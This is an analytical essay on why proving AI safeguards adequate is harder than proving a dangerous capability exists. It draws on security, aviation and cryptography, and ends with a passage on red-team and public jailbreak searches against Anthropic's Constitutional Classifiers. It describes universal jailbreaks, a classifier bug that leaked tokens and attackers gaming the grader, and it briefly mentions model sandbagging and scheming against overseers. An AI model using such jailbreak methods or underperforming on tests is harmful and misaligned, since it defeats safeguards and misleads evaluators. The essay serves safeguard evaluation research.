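# Why it is harder to show that AI safeguards are adequate than that a capability threshold has been crossed

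## The two claims and the evidence each one needs

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish policies on what they will do when a model could help someone cause great harm. These policies are usually called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of them. The frameworks share the idea of a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises stronger protection. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, names California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on these frameworks.

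An earlier policy from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, set a capability threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a model with that ability, Anthropic required one set of measures against misuse by users and another against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

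Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers train the model to refuse, run classifiers (programs that screen prompts and answers), monitor accounts and ban some of them. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. Developers and outside evaluators use red teams, which are people or programs that attack the system, to find jailbreaks before criminals do. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools, such as a search engine. A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources.

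### Finding and not finding

A developer with a safety framework sooner or later has to make one of two claims about a model. The capability claim is that the model can do X, where X is some dangerous task. The adequacy claim is that the safeguards suffice. Their logical forms differ:

Capability claim: ∃e such that the model does X under e.

Adequacy claim: ∀a ∈ A(T, B), harm(a) < h.

Here e is a method of elicitation, meaning a way to draw out the most a model can do. A(T, B) is the set of attacks that attackers of type T can mount within a budget B of time and money, harm(a) is the harm attack a causes (zero if the attack fails), and h is the level of harm the developer considers tolerable. ∃ means "there exists", so one working example proves the capability claim. ∀ means "for every", and the set A(T, B) is practically endless. It contains every conversation, in every language, that such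 an attacker could try within the budget, including methods nobody has thought of yet, so a thousand failed attacks do not rule out a successful one.

The same difference appears across AI security research. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, writes that "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential". An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system less useful. Zhang suspects that this helps explain why attack papers outnumber defence papers, by 644 to 518 in the bibliographies of 16 review articles. The gap is modest, and publishing habits probably account for part of it, since the ratio is about two to one at security conferences and close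 to even at AI conferences.

One success doesn't always prove that a capability threshold has been crossed. The success should be reproducible, because a grader can mistake a confident wrong answer for a dangerous right one. If the threshold is defined in terms of helping people, a correct answer isn't enough, and uplift is much harder to prove. Similarly, an attack can refute an adequacy claim only if it lies inside A(T, B). A jailbreak that takes professionals three months to find is weak evidence against a claim about novices with a free weekend. If a developer states the claim as a limit on the total risk from all attackers together, a single jailbreak is evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it.

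With those provisos, each claim and its denial line up as follows.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability present: some way of prompting the model gets X | One reproducible success | Only a search through every way of prompting |
| Capability absent: no way of prompting the model gets X | Only a search through every way of prompting | One reproducible success |
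| Safeguards insufficient: some attack within the stated limits does serious harm | One such attack | Only a search through every attack within the limits |
| Safeguards sufficient: no attack within the stated limits does serious harm | Only a search through every attack within the limits | One such attack |

The claim that a model lacks a capability has the same weakness as the claim that its safeguards are sufficient. An evaluator who fails to elicit a capability may have prompted the model badly, and someone with a better method may succeed next month. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a related objection to a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated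 use) in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its overseers. The reviewers point out that tests observe behaviour on particular tasks, whereas the claim is that the model lacks an internal capability. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, they hold that such tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves support a high-stakes decision to deploy.

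How hard the evaluator tried matters a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point. Its framework listed sensible techniques: careful prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and giving the model tools. But it offered no evidence that this would match the effort real threat actors might make.

To justify releasing a model, a developer has to show a negative whichever claim it makes. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The first condition requires showing that nobody can draw out the capability, and the second that nobody can get past the safeguards. Only a decision to add protection can rest on a positive finding.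 So the asymmetry is between finding something and not finding it. Claims about capability thresholds look easy to establish mainly because people think of the case where the test finds the capability.

### What an adaptive adversary adds

The two negatives still differ, because evaluators looking for a capability examine something that mostly stays the same. The model's weights do not change between prompts, and the evaluators can use whatever access the developer gives them. One exception is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability because it has detected a test. The reviewers of the DeepMind safety case complained that it did not rule this out.

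Safeguard evaluators have to stand in for attackers, many of whom will start work only after the evaluation has ended. An adaptive adversary studies a defence and changes method in response, so a competent one will not bother to repeat attacks that failed last year. According to Zhang, reviews of the field keep finding defences that researchers tested only against attackers who did not adapt. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute accordingly advises developers to reassess safeguards at regular intervals, because safeguards that were sufficient at deployment can become inadequate as new jailbreaks develop. Methods for eliciting a model's capabilities also improve after release, but the people improving them are not usually trying to defeat the evaluator's last result.

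Because attackers adapt, a long period without incidents is also weak evidence that safeguards are adequate. Attackers take the easiest route. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between kinds of risk, so that a terrorist refused by one model could try another. If a well-defended model goes a year without incidents, that may partly be because competing models were easier to misuse.

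### Herley's argument

Computer security met this difficulty well before AI developers did. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research (2016) considers the set of all things, such as passwords, programs and techniques, that will avoid bad outcomes. A breach shows that something is outside this set, but no observation can show that something is inside it, because "will avoid" refers to a future with no end date, and a system without known flaws may have flaws nobody has found. His example is a password of six lowercase letters, which he had used at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not show that the password is secure, nor does it refute someone who insists that an attacker will eventually guess it.

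Herley concludes from this that experience can refute the claim that a defensive measure is sufficient, but never the claim that it is necessary. A measure is sufficient if every system that uses it is secure, so a single breached system that used it refutes the claim. A measure is necessary if every secure system uses it. Refuting that would take a secure system that does without the measure, and no one can observe that a system is secure.

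In practice, security measures therefore accumulate. A new attack, even an imagined one, can justify adding a measure, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary. For example, using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. If that rule is treated as necessary for a hundred accounts, with random passwords of moderate strength, the user has to memorise 4,525 random bits, which Herley equates with memorising the first 1,362 places of π. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, add that experts began recommending digits and special characters in 1978, but that about three decades passed before researchers seriously checked whether such rules produced the random-looking passwords they were meant to, and found that they did not.

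Herley thinks it helps only a little to retreat to the weaker claim that a measure improves security. If people who use the measure fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can reply that it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks.

Under Herley's distinction, "Our safeguards suffice" is a claim that can be refuted, since a jailbreak would disprove it. "We need this classifier" is not, because if a developer switches the classifier off and no disaster follows, that might be luck. AI safeguards are therefore likely to accumulate much as password rules did, and each layer may turn away some legitimate users. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks developers to report how often safeguards block harmless prompts, which would at least put this drawback on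 record. Unlike the writers of password rules, developers can have a red team attack the same model with and without the classifier and compare how long a jailbreak takes. This tests the classifier's effect on the red team, but it doesn't settle what would happen with real attackers.

Herley's remedy is similar. A claim becomes testable once its author states the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, or a period within which the predicted event should happen. These conditions must be specific, because if a claim concerns "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its author can always answer that the attacker was not motivated enough, or was too motivated. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley suggested, as a rule of thumb, trying to describe the evidence that would convince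 you that you are wrong. The AI Security Institute also asks developers to write down what their safeguards must prevent, against which threat actors and on what assumptions. T, B and h serve the same purpose in the adequacy claim, because without them nobody can say what would count as a failure.

Real attackers need not respect the limits that an adequacy claim states. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers backed its 8,700 lines of code with 200,000 lines of mathematical proof that it kept secrets. Four years later, the Spectre attack got secrets out by measuring small differences in execution time, which the proof did not cover. Herley and van Oorschot think such proofs are still useful because they concentrate doubt on their assumptions, so people know where to look. A well-specified adequacy claim can similarly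 show people which assumptions to check, even though its evidence is weaker than a proof.

### When a failed search counts

Failed attacks can still provide evidence, weak or strong, because Herley's argument is about proof. Herley and van Oorschot cite the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a claim would be unlikely to pass unless it were true. Failing to find a flaw is negative evidence, and it carries weight when the search would probably have found a flaw if there had been one.

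Software testing offers a good example. A tool named Csmith tests compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, by giving them randomly generated inputs. According to *The HACMS program*, Csmith's developers reported 325 bugs in various C compilers in 2011. One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. About six years of processor time turned up no bugs in its middle stage of translation, where every other compiler tested had them. This result is persuasive more because the same search had found bugs in all the other compilers than because it ran for six years.

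Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that before anyone gives weight to a red team's failure to find a capability, the team should test its procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to have that capability, and report how often it succeeds. If the procedure misses the capability there, missing it in another model is weak evidence that it is absent. The procedure should also give different results on a model that really is safe, since a method that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often cannot distinguish them. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the success rate. Kaur also shows that the asymmetry does not always hold. Where harmful outputs are fairly common, a clean result on a few hundred prompts can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. For rare and catastrophic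 harms, the observed failure is stronger evidence than the clean result.

Even a severe test covers only the attacks that the testers knew how to mount at the time. Böhme compares security tools to a fishing net and argues that for every net there is a fish that slips through. He opens with the Pwn2Own hacking contest, where one contestant, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Paul succeeded against Chrome even though it has some 3.5 billion users and Google has a dedicated red team reputed to be the best in the world.

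## Flight software and ciphers: how older fields certify what testing cannot show

Aircraft engineers have to show that catastrophic failures will almost never happen, even when nobody is trying to cause them. In civil aviation, the usual limit for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this from an overall objective of fewer than one accident per ten million hours. A large aircraft has roughly 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even a system that only just met the limit would have about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many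 such systems.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record would be surprising if p were large, so the record puts an upper limit on p. For 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

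n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For example, an evaluator who draws 300 prompts at random from a model's ordinary traffic and finds no harmful answer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts produce one.

A limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut this to 342 years, provided nobody changed the software in the meantime.

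Butler and Finelli studied this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that no statistical method could avoid it. They considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single test unit that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114,000 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

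Programmers could try to shorten testing by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as they remove bugs, but finding enough of the bugs can still take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

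Redundancy gives less protection than a simple calculation suggests, because separately written programs do not fail independently. In a redundant system, three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft's computers vote on the output. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson gave 27 separately written versions of a program a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are intrinsically harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

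Testing can't establish that versions fail independently either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen a thousand times more often than independence implies. A century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

AI developers who stack several safeguards can likewise multiply their miss rates only if the safeguards fail independently. If refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring did so, and each missed 1% of attacks, only one attack in a million would get past all three. But a request that looks innocent enough to get past one safeguard may well get past the others, and attackers will look for such requests.

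### How little past success supports

Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem from the Bayesian side, where one starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. Let λ be the unknown failure rate, and suppose that an observer starts out with no opinion about it, treating every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that density gives

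P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting a billion more is about one in a million.

Starting with a more favourable opinion of the system helps, but then most of the confidence comes from that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that must have at least an even chance of running for a million hours but is tested for only 1,000. To believe after the test that the system meets this requirement, an observer must have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began.

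A developer's track record is not much better evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past applications, and the observer again started with no opinion, the expected probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten applications, this is 11/12, so the chance of failure is one in twelve. An AI company that had released ten models without a disaster could claim no better odds for the eleventh on its record alone, and could claim these only if the new model were no more capable than the others and faced the same attackers.

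Extremely reliable software exists. The Bell system's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from operating many switches for years, and a regulator has to decide before a system has any such record.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and thought their basic message still held. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, since this depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but with so much testing, the main doubt becomes something else, such as whether the program that marks the test results is correct.

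### What regulators accept instead

Aircraft regulators allow flight software even though testing cannot show that it is as reliable as required. Littlewood and Strigini quote the avionics industry's certification standard, whose drafters considered numerical requirements for software errors but decided that no existing method of estimating the probability of such errors was trustworthy enough. The standard therefore gives guidance on good practice and documentation instead of setting numerical requirements. Littlewood and Strigini critically paraphrase this as meaning that, since nobody can prove the required reliability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

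The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out that other method in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers must assume that any single component will fail during any flight, however unlikely, and design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. They use backup systems, physical separation and safety margins. For complex electronics and software they add "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the code. They also calculate probabilities, but the FAA wants these to complement engineering judgement, not replace it.

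If a manufacturer can't show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure. By that standard, two AI classifiers trained on the same examples would probably count as one safeguard until someone showed that they fail independently.

It is unclear how much confidence a good process deserves. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the recommended practices make software more reliable. They were astonished that engineers who use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, still could not agree on what following it proves about the finished system. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but that record comes from an industry that changes slowly and investigates its accidents thoroughly, so it is weak evidence about a new kind of product.

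Britain's nuclear regulator took another approach, which was to rely less on the software. It told assessors in its guidelines never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to use separate systems to provide the rest of the required safety. Governments could do something similar for AI by making it harder to turn dangerous advice into a weapon, for instance by controlling materials. Developers would then need to prove less about the model's safeguards.

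### Where an adversary breaks the argument

All the arithmetic so far assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will meet in operation, and they add that nobody can measure reliability in one environment and use it to predict reliability in another. Let D be the distribution of inputs in ordinary use, and F the set of inputs on which the system fails. Then

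p = P(x ∈ F), where x is drawn at random from D.

Testing that finds no failures shows that ordinary users will rarely trigger one, but not that no input can. Attackers choose their inputs rather than sampling them from ordinary use, and any input that causes a failure will do. Suppose that one ordinary prompt in a billion gets dangerous help from a model. A tester could run a hundred million random prompts and would most likely find nothing. An attacker who works out why that prompt succeeds can use it every day and post it online.

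Ordinary testing also tends to leave behind faults that an attacker can use. Programmers find the faults that cause frequent errors first, so they fix those first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A user can safely ignore such a fault, but it is as useful as any other to an attacker who knows how to trigger it.

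Aviation regulators have kept this problem out of their calculation. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider external events such as lightning, ice and bird strikes, but its definition of those events excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts", so the one-in-a-billion figure covers only accidents.

Sampling attackers instead of inputs can repair the statistics. If n attackers chosen at random from some population all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of that population who would succeed on their first attempt. A statistical bound on jailbreaks, like the one in the AI Security Leaderboard, therefore holds only for attackers who resemble the testers and have similar budgets. It is harder to justify treating attackers' results as independent, because after one attacker publishes a working method, the success rate of all the others jumps.

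### Why people trust ciphers

Cryptographers have always assumed that an intelligent enemy chooses the inputs. Their main theoretical tool is the security reduction, a proof that breaking a cipher is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem. The proof supplies a procedure R that converts any successful attack into a solution. If C is the cipher and P the problem, then

∀a: if attack a breaks C, then R(a) solves P.

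For some ciphers, cryptographers have proved that any efficient attack would also provide an efficient method for solving a particular mathematical problem. If no such method exists, then no efficient attack on the cipher exists either. This rules out even efficient attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no amount of testing could do.

But nobody has proved that P is hard. Its hardness is another negative claim, and the evidence for it is that many people have tried to solve P and failed. The reduction is still valuable because it replaces an endless variety of possible attacks with one precisely stated problem. Mathematicians can study that problem for decades, and every failed attempt to solve it adds to the evidence for the same claim.

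A reduction also covers only the mathematics. Böhme mentions SHA-3, a standard method for computing digital fingerprints of files. Its design is very well regarded, but the most widely used implementation had an ordinary programming error that let attackers bypass it and even run their own code on the victim's machine.

AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, has no reduction that ties it to a well-known problem. People trust it because experts have attacked it in public for a quarter of a century. As Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) put it in a joint statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This record is the strongest kind of negative evidence available, because the design is public and does not change, and anyone who breaks it becomes famous.

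Even so, this kind of scrutiny sometimes fails. SIKE was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, to find ciphers that could withstand quantum computers. Its basic design dated from 2011, and it had survived three rounds of NIST's review. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack, based on a theorem from 1997, that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest recommended size in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a secret map between elliptic curves, but it also published extra information about that map, which the attack exploited. The attack did not solve the more general problem, in which that information is unavailable. Too little of the earlier scrutiny had gone to the special version of the problem on which SIKE depended.

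### Margins

Cryptographers guard against gradual progress by leaving a margin. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. Cryptographers can also measure the margin by attacking weakened versions of a cipher. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, so researchers try to break versions with fewer rounds and see how close they can get to the full number.

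Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks found by one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview. The first improves on earlier attacks against AES with a reduced number of rounds, and does not threaten the full cipher. The second is against HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate in a NIST competition. According to The Hacker News (2026), it cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still too many steps to carry out.

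HAWK's larger versions thus lost much of their security margin but remained unbroken in practice. Its designers withdrew it anyway, 17 hours after the attack became public, though they had known of it for weeks. The model needed about 60 hours to find the attack, whereas HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to the company newsletter qtonicquantum.

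### The lattice results of November 2026

Several of NIST's new standards are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on a version of "learning with errors", the problem of finding a set of secret numbers from many linear equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure to keep keys short and calculations fast. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks ignore this structure and treat such lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones.

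On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal model, that uses the structure. A panel of cryptographers that had studied the work for two weeks published its view the same day, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a lattice built from a fixed number of blocks of size n, its running time grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, far slower than exponential growth. Standards that reached higher security by enlarging n would gain much less from it than cryptographers had believed.

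In fact they keep n at 256 and add more blocks. At these sizes the new attack is much worse than the old ones, which are already impractical. The panel calculated that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

This confidence seems justified for now, but it depends on the gap between what the attack can do today and what it would take to break the real standards. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon and does not know whether the improvements will make those standards easier to break. It recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems whose ciphers are easy to replace.

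The panel also treated Anthropic's failures as evidence. The company had found no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. The panel called this meaningful support for the security of systems based on these lattices. It asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. Without these details, others can learn little from a failed search, as Kaur argued about AI red teams.

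A less reassuring case emerged the same week. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed" and pose no immediate threat to the public. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected systems. However, the National Security Agency listed methods it wants people to look for, and the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from that list, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet connections, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

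If Valsorda is right, one of the longest and best-motivated searches in computer security missed a serious weakness that AI models then found. A failed search is evidence about what searchers of that ability can find, so when much better searchers appear, some of the search has to be repeated. Safeguards that human red teams have tested will likewise need some retesting once attackers have strong AI models.

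### A proof for image classifiers

Machine learning has one well-known way of proving that no attack within stated limits will work. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter started from the fact that tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Their method adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up, then no change to the image smaller than

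R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and R is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, each treated as a long list of numbers.

The probabilities come from sampling, much as in the rule of three. Sampling is valid here because the defender draws the noise, and the attacker chooses the image but cannot influence the noise. The theorem then derives the guarantee from those probabilities.

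The guarantee is narrow, however. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method classified 49% of test images correctly with a guarantee against any change smaller than 0.5. An image of the usual size consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them shifts each one by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Turning the picture slightly or cropping it usually changes the numbers by far more than the guarantee covers, so the proof no longer applies.

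### What language-model safeguards lack

A jailbreak has no such natural measure of size. Two prompts can differ in every word and still request the same thing, and changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous. A certificate that covered all prompts within a few characters of a tested one would miss nearly everything an attacker might try.

Breaking a well-designed cipher would mean solving a problem that has defeated generations of mathematicians. The proof of such a link is called a reduction, and no one has found one for AI safeguards. As far as anyone knows, a person can jailbreak a model without solving any other hard problem. Failed attacks on one company's classifier therefore add little to what people know about another's.

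Cryptographers can also define exactly what counts as a break. In one common definition, an attacker picks two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and breaks the cipher by guessing which it is noticeably more often than half the time. AI developers have no comparable definition of dangerous help. The same paragraph about a virus might help one user with coursework and give another a missing step toward causing harm. AES has also stayed the same since 2001, while developers replace their models and retrain their classifiers within months, so much of the evidence from past attacks concerns systems no longer in use.

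The missing safety margin may be the hardest of these gaps to fill. Mechanical engineers can build a part to carry several times its expected load, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no identifiable stress to over-design against. A developer can make a classifier stricter, which also blocks more harmless requests, but no formula converts that into extra work for the attacker. Red teams can measure how long a jailbreak takes them, using the methods they know. Cryptographers can also calculate the work required only for attacks they know, and SIKE was broken by one its designers had not foreseen. But they can do the calculation for every key size and choose accordingly. Adding ten bits to the key typically makes the best known attack take about a thousand times more computation.

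## Constitutional Classifiers: what thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks showed

Anthropic has published detailed records of searches for ways to break Constitutional Classifiers, a family of screening programs it uses as a safeguard. Some of these searches found a universal jailbreak and others did not, so we can estimate how much evidence a failed search provides that a safeguard is adequate.

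*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train the classifiers. Developers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. In the paper's example on chemical weapons, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes many prompts and answers for each category on the list. Software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train the classifiers on the results, adding harmless text so that the classifiers learn to let ordinary requests through.

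The original system has two classifiers, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system stops the answer. To cover a new danger, developers can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

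### The invited search

Sharma and colleagues built a prototype to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid outsiders to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. Participants had to find a single method that got the model to answer all ten questions they were given about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it covered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. The researchers' best estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400. They calibrated the estimate with participants' own accounts of their time, so it may be too high.

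An answer counted as a success if another language model judged that it had at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

One report did seem to succeed at first, because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair for judging the classifiers themselves. But it should count against the claim that the safeguards are adequate, since an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system. The SHA-3 error was similar in that a sound design was implemented incorrectly.

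The absence of a universal jailbreak also depends on how the researchers defined one. Nine reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, and might have counted as universal jailbreaks if the test had required most of the questions instead of all. The programmer Simon Willison similarly objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

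Sharma and colleagues chose the strict criterion because they think a novice would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. In an illustrative model, they assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer to a step 60% of the time and partial information otherwise. The attacker would then get detailed answers to every step of a ten-step project only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and an attacker could fill some of the gaps from a textbook or another company's model. On the other hand, several of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading and probably contained less useful information than their scores suggest.

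A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. A model that refused everything would have passed the same test perfectly. The researchers then built a less compute-intensive version, whose classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. For the paper, they tested this version only with automated attacks, 86% of which succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore done on the prototype, not on the version with the low refusal rate.

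### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version trained to block questions about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight levels with one question each. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the research paper, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats. The 339 appear to include only people who passed the first level.

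Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline case, partly because this second participant had to supply parts of an answer to pass the last level. The other two got answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The four received a total of $55,000.

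Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the four needed 50 hours on average, and each needed at least 33. Getting the eighth answer took at least three hours, even after they had the other seven. On seven of the eight questions, the passing answers were less detailed than an unprotected model's would have been. But participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so it is unclear how much more they could have obtained.

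Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions and see what happened. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have retrained them. In a test using records from the invited search, training on variations of the earlier attacks reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%.

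The two groups attacked different classifiers with different questions, and the prototype was probably harder to break because it refused so much, so we can't conclude that the invited search missed a jailbreak that the public then found. But the challenge shows that a clean result for one version of a safeguard may not carry over to the next. Anthropic acknowledged the same problem when it deployed another version with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its testers had already found what its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks".

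### The second generation

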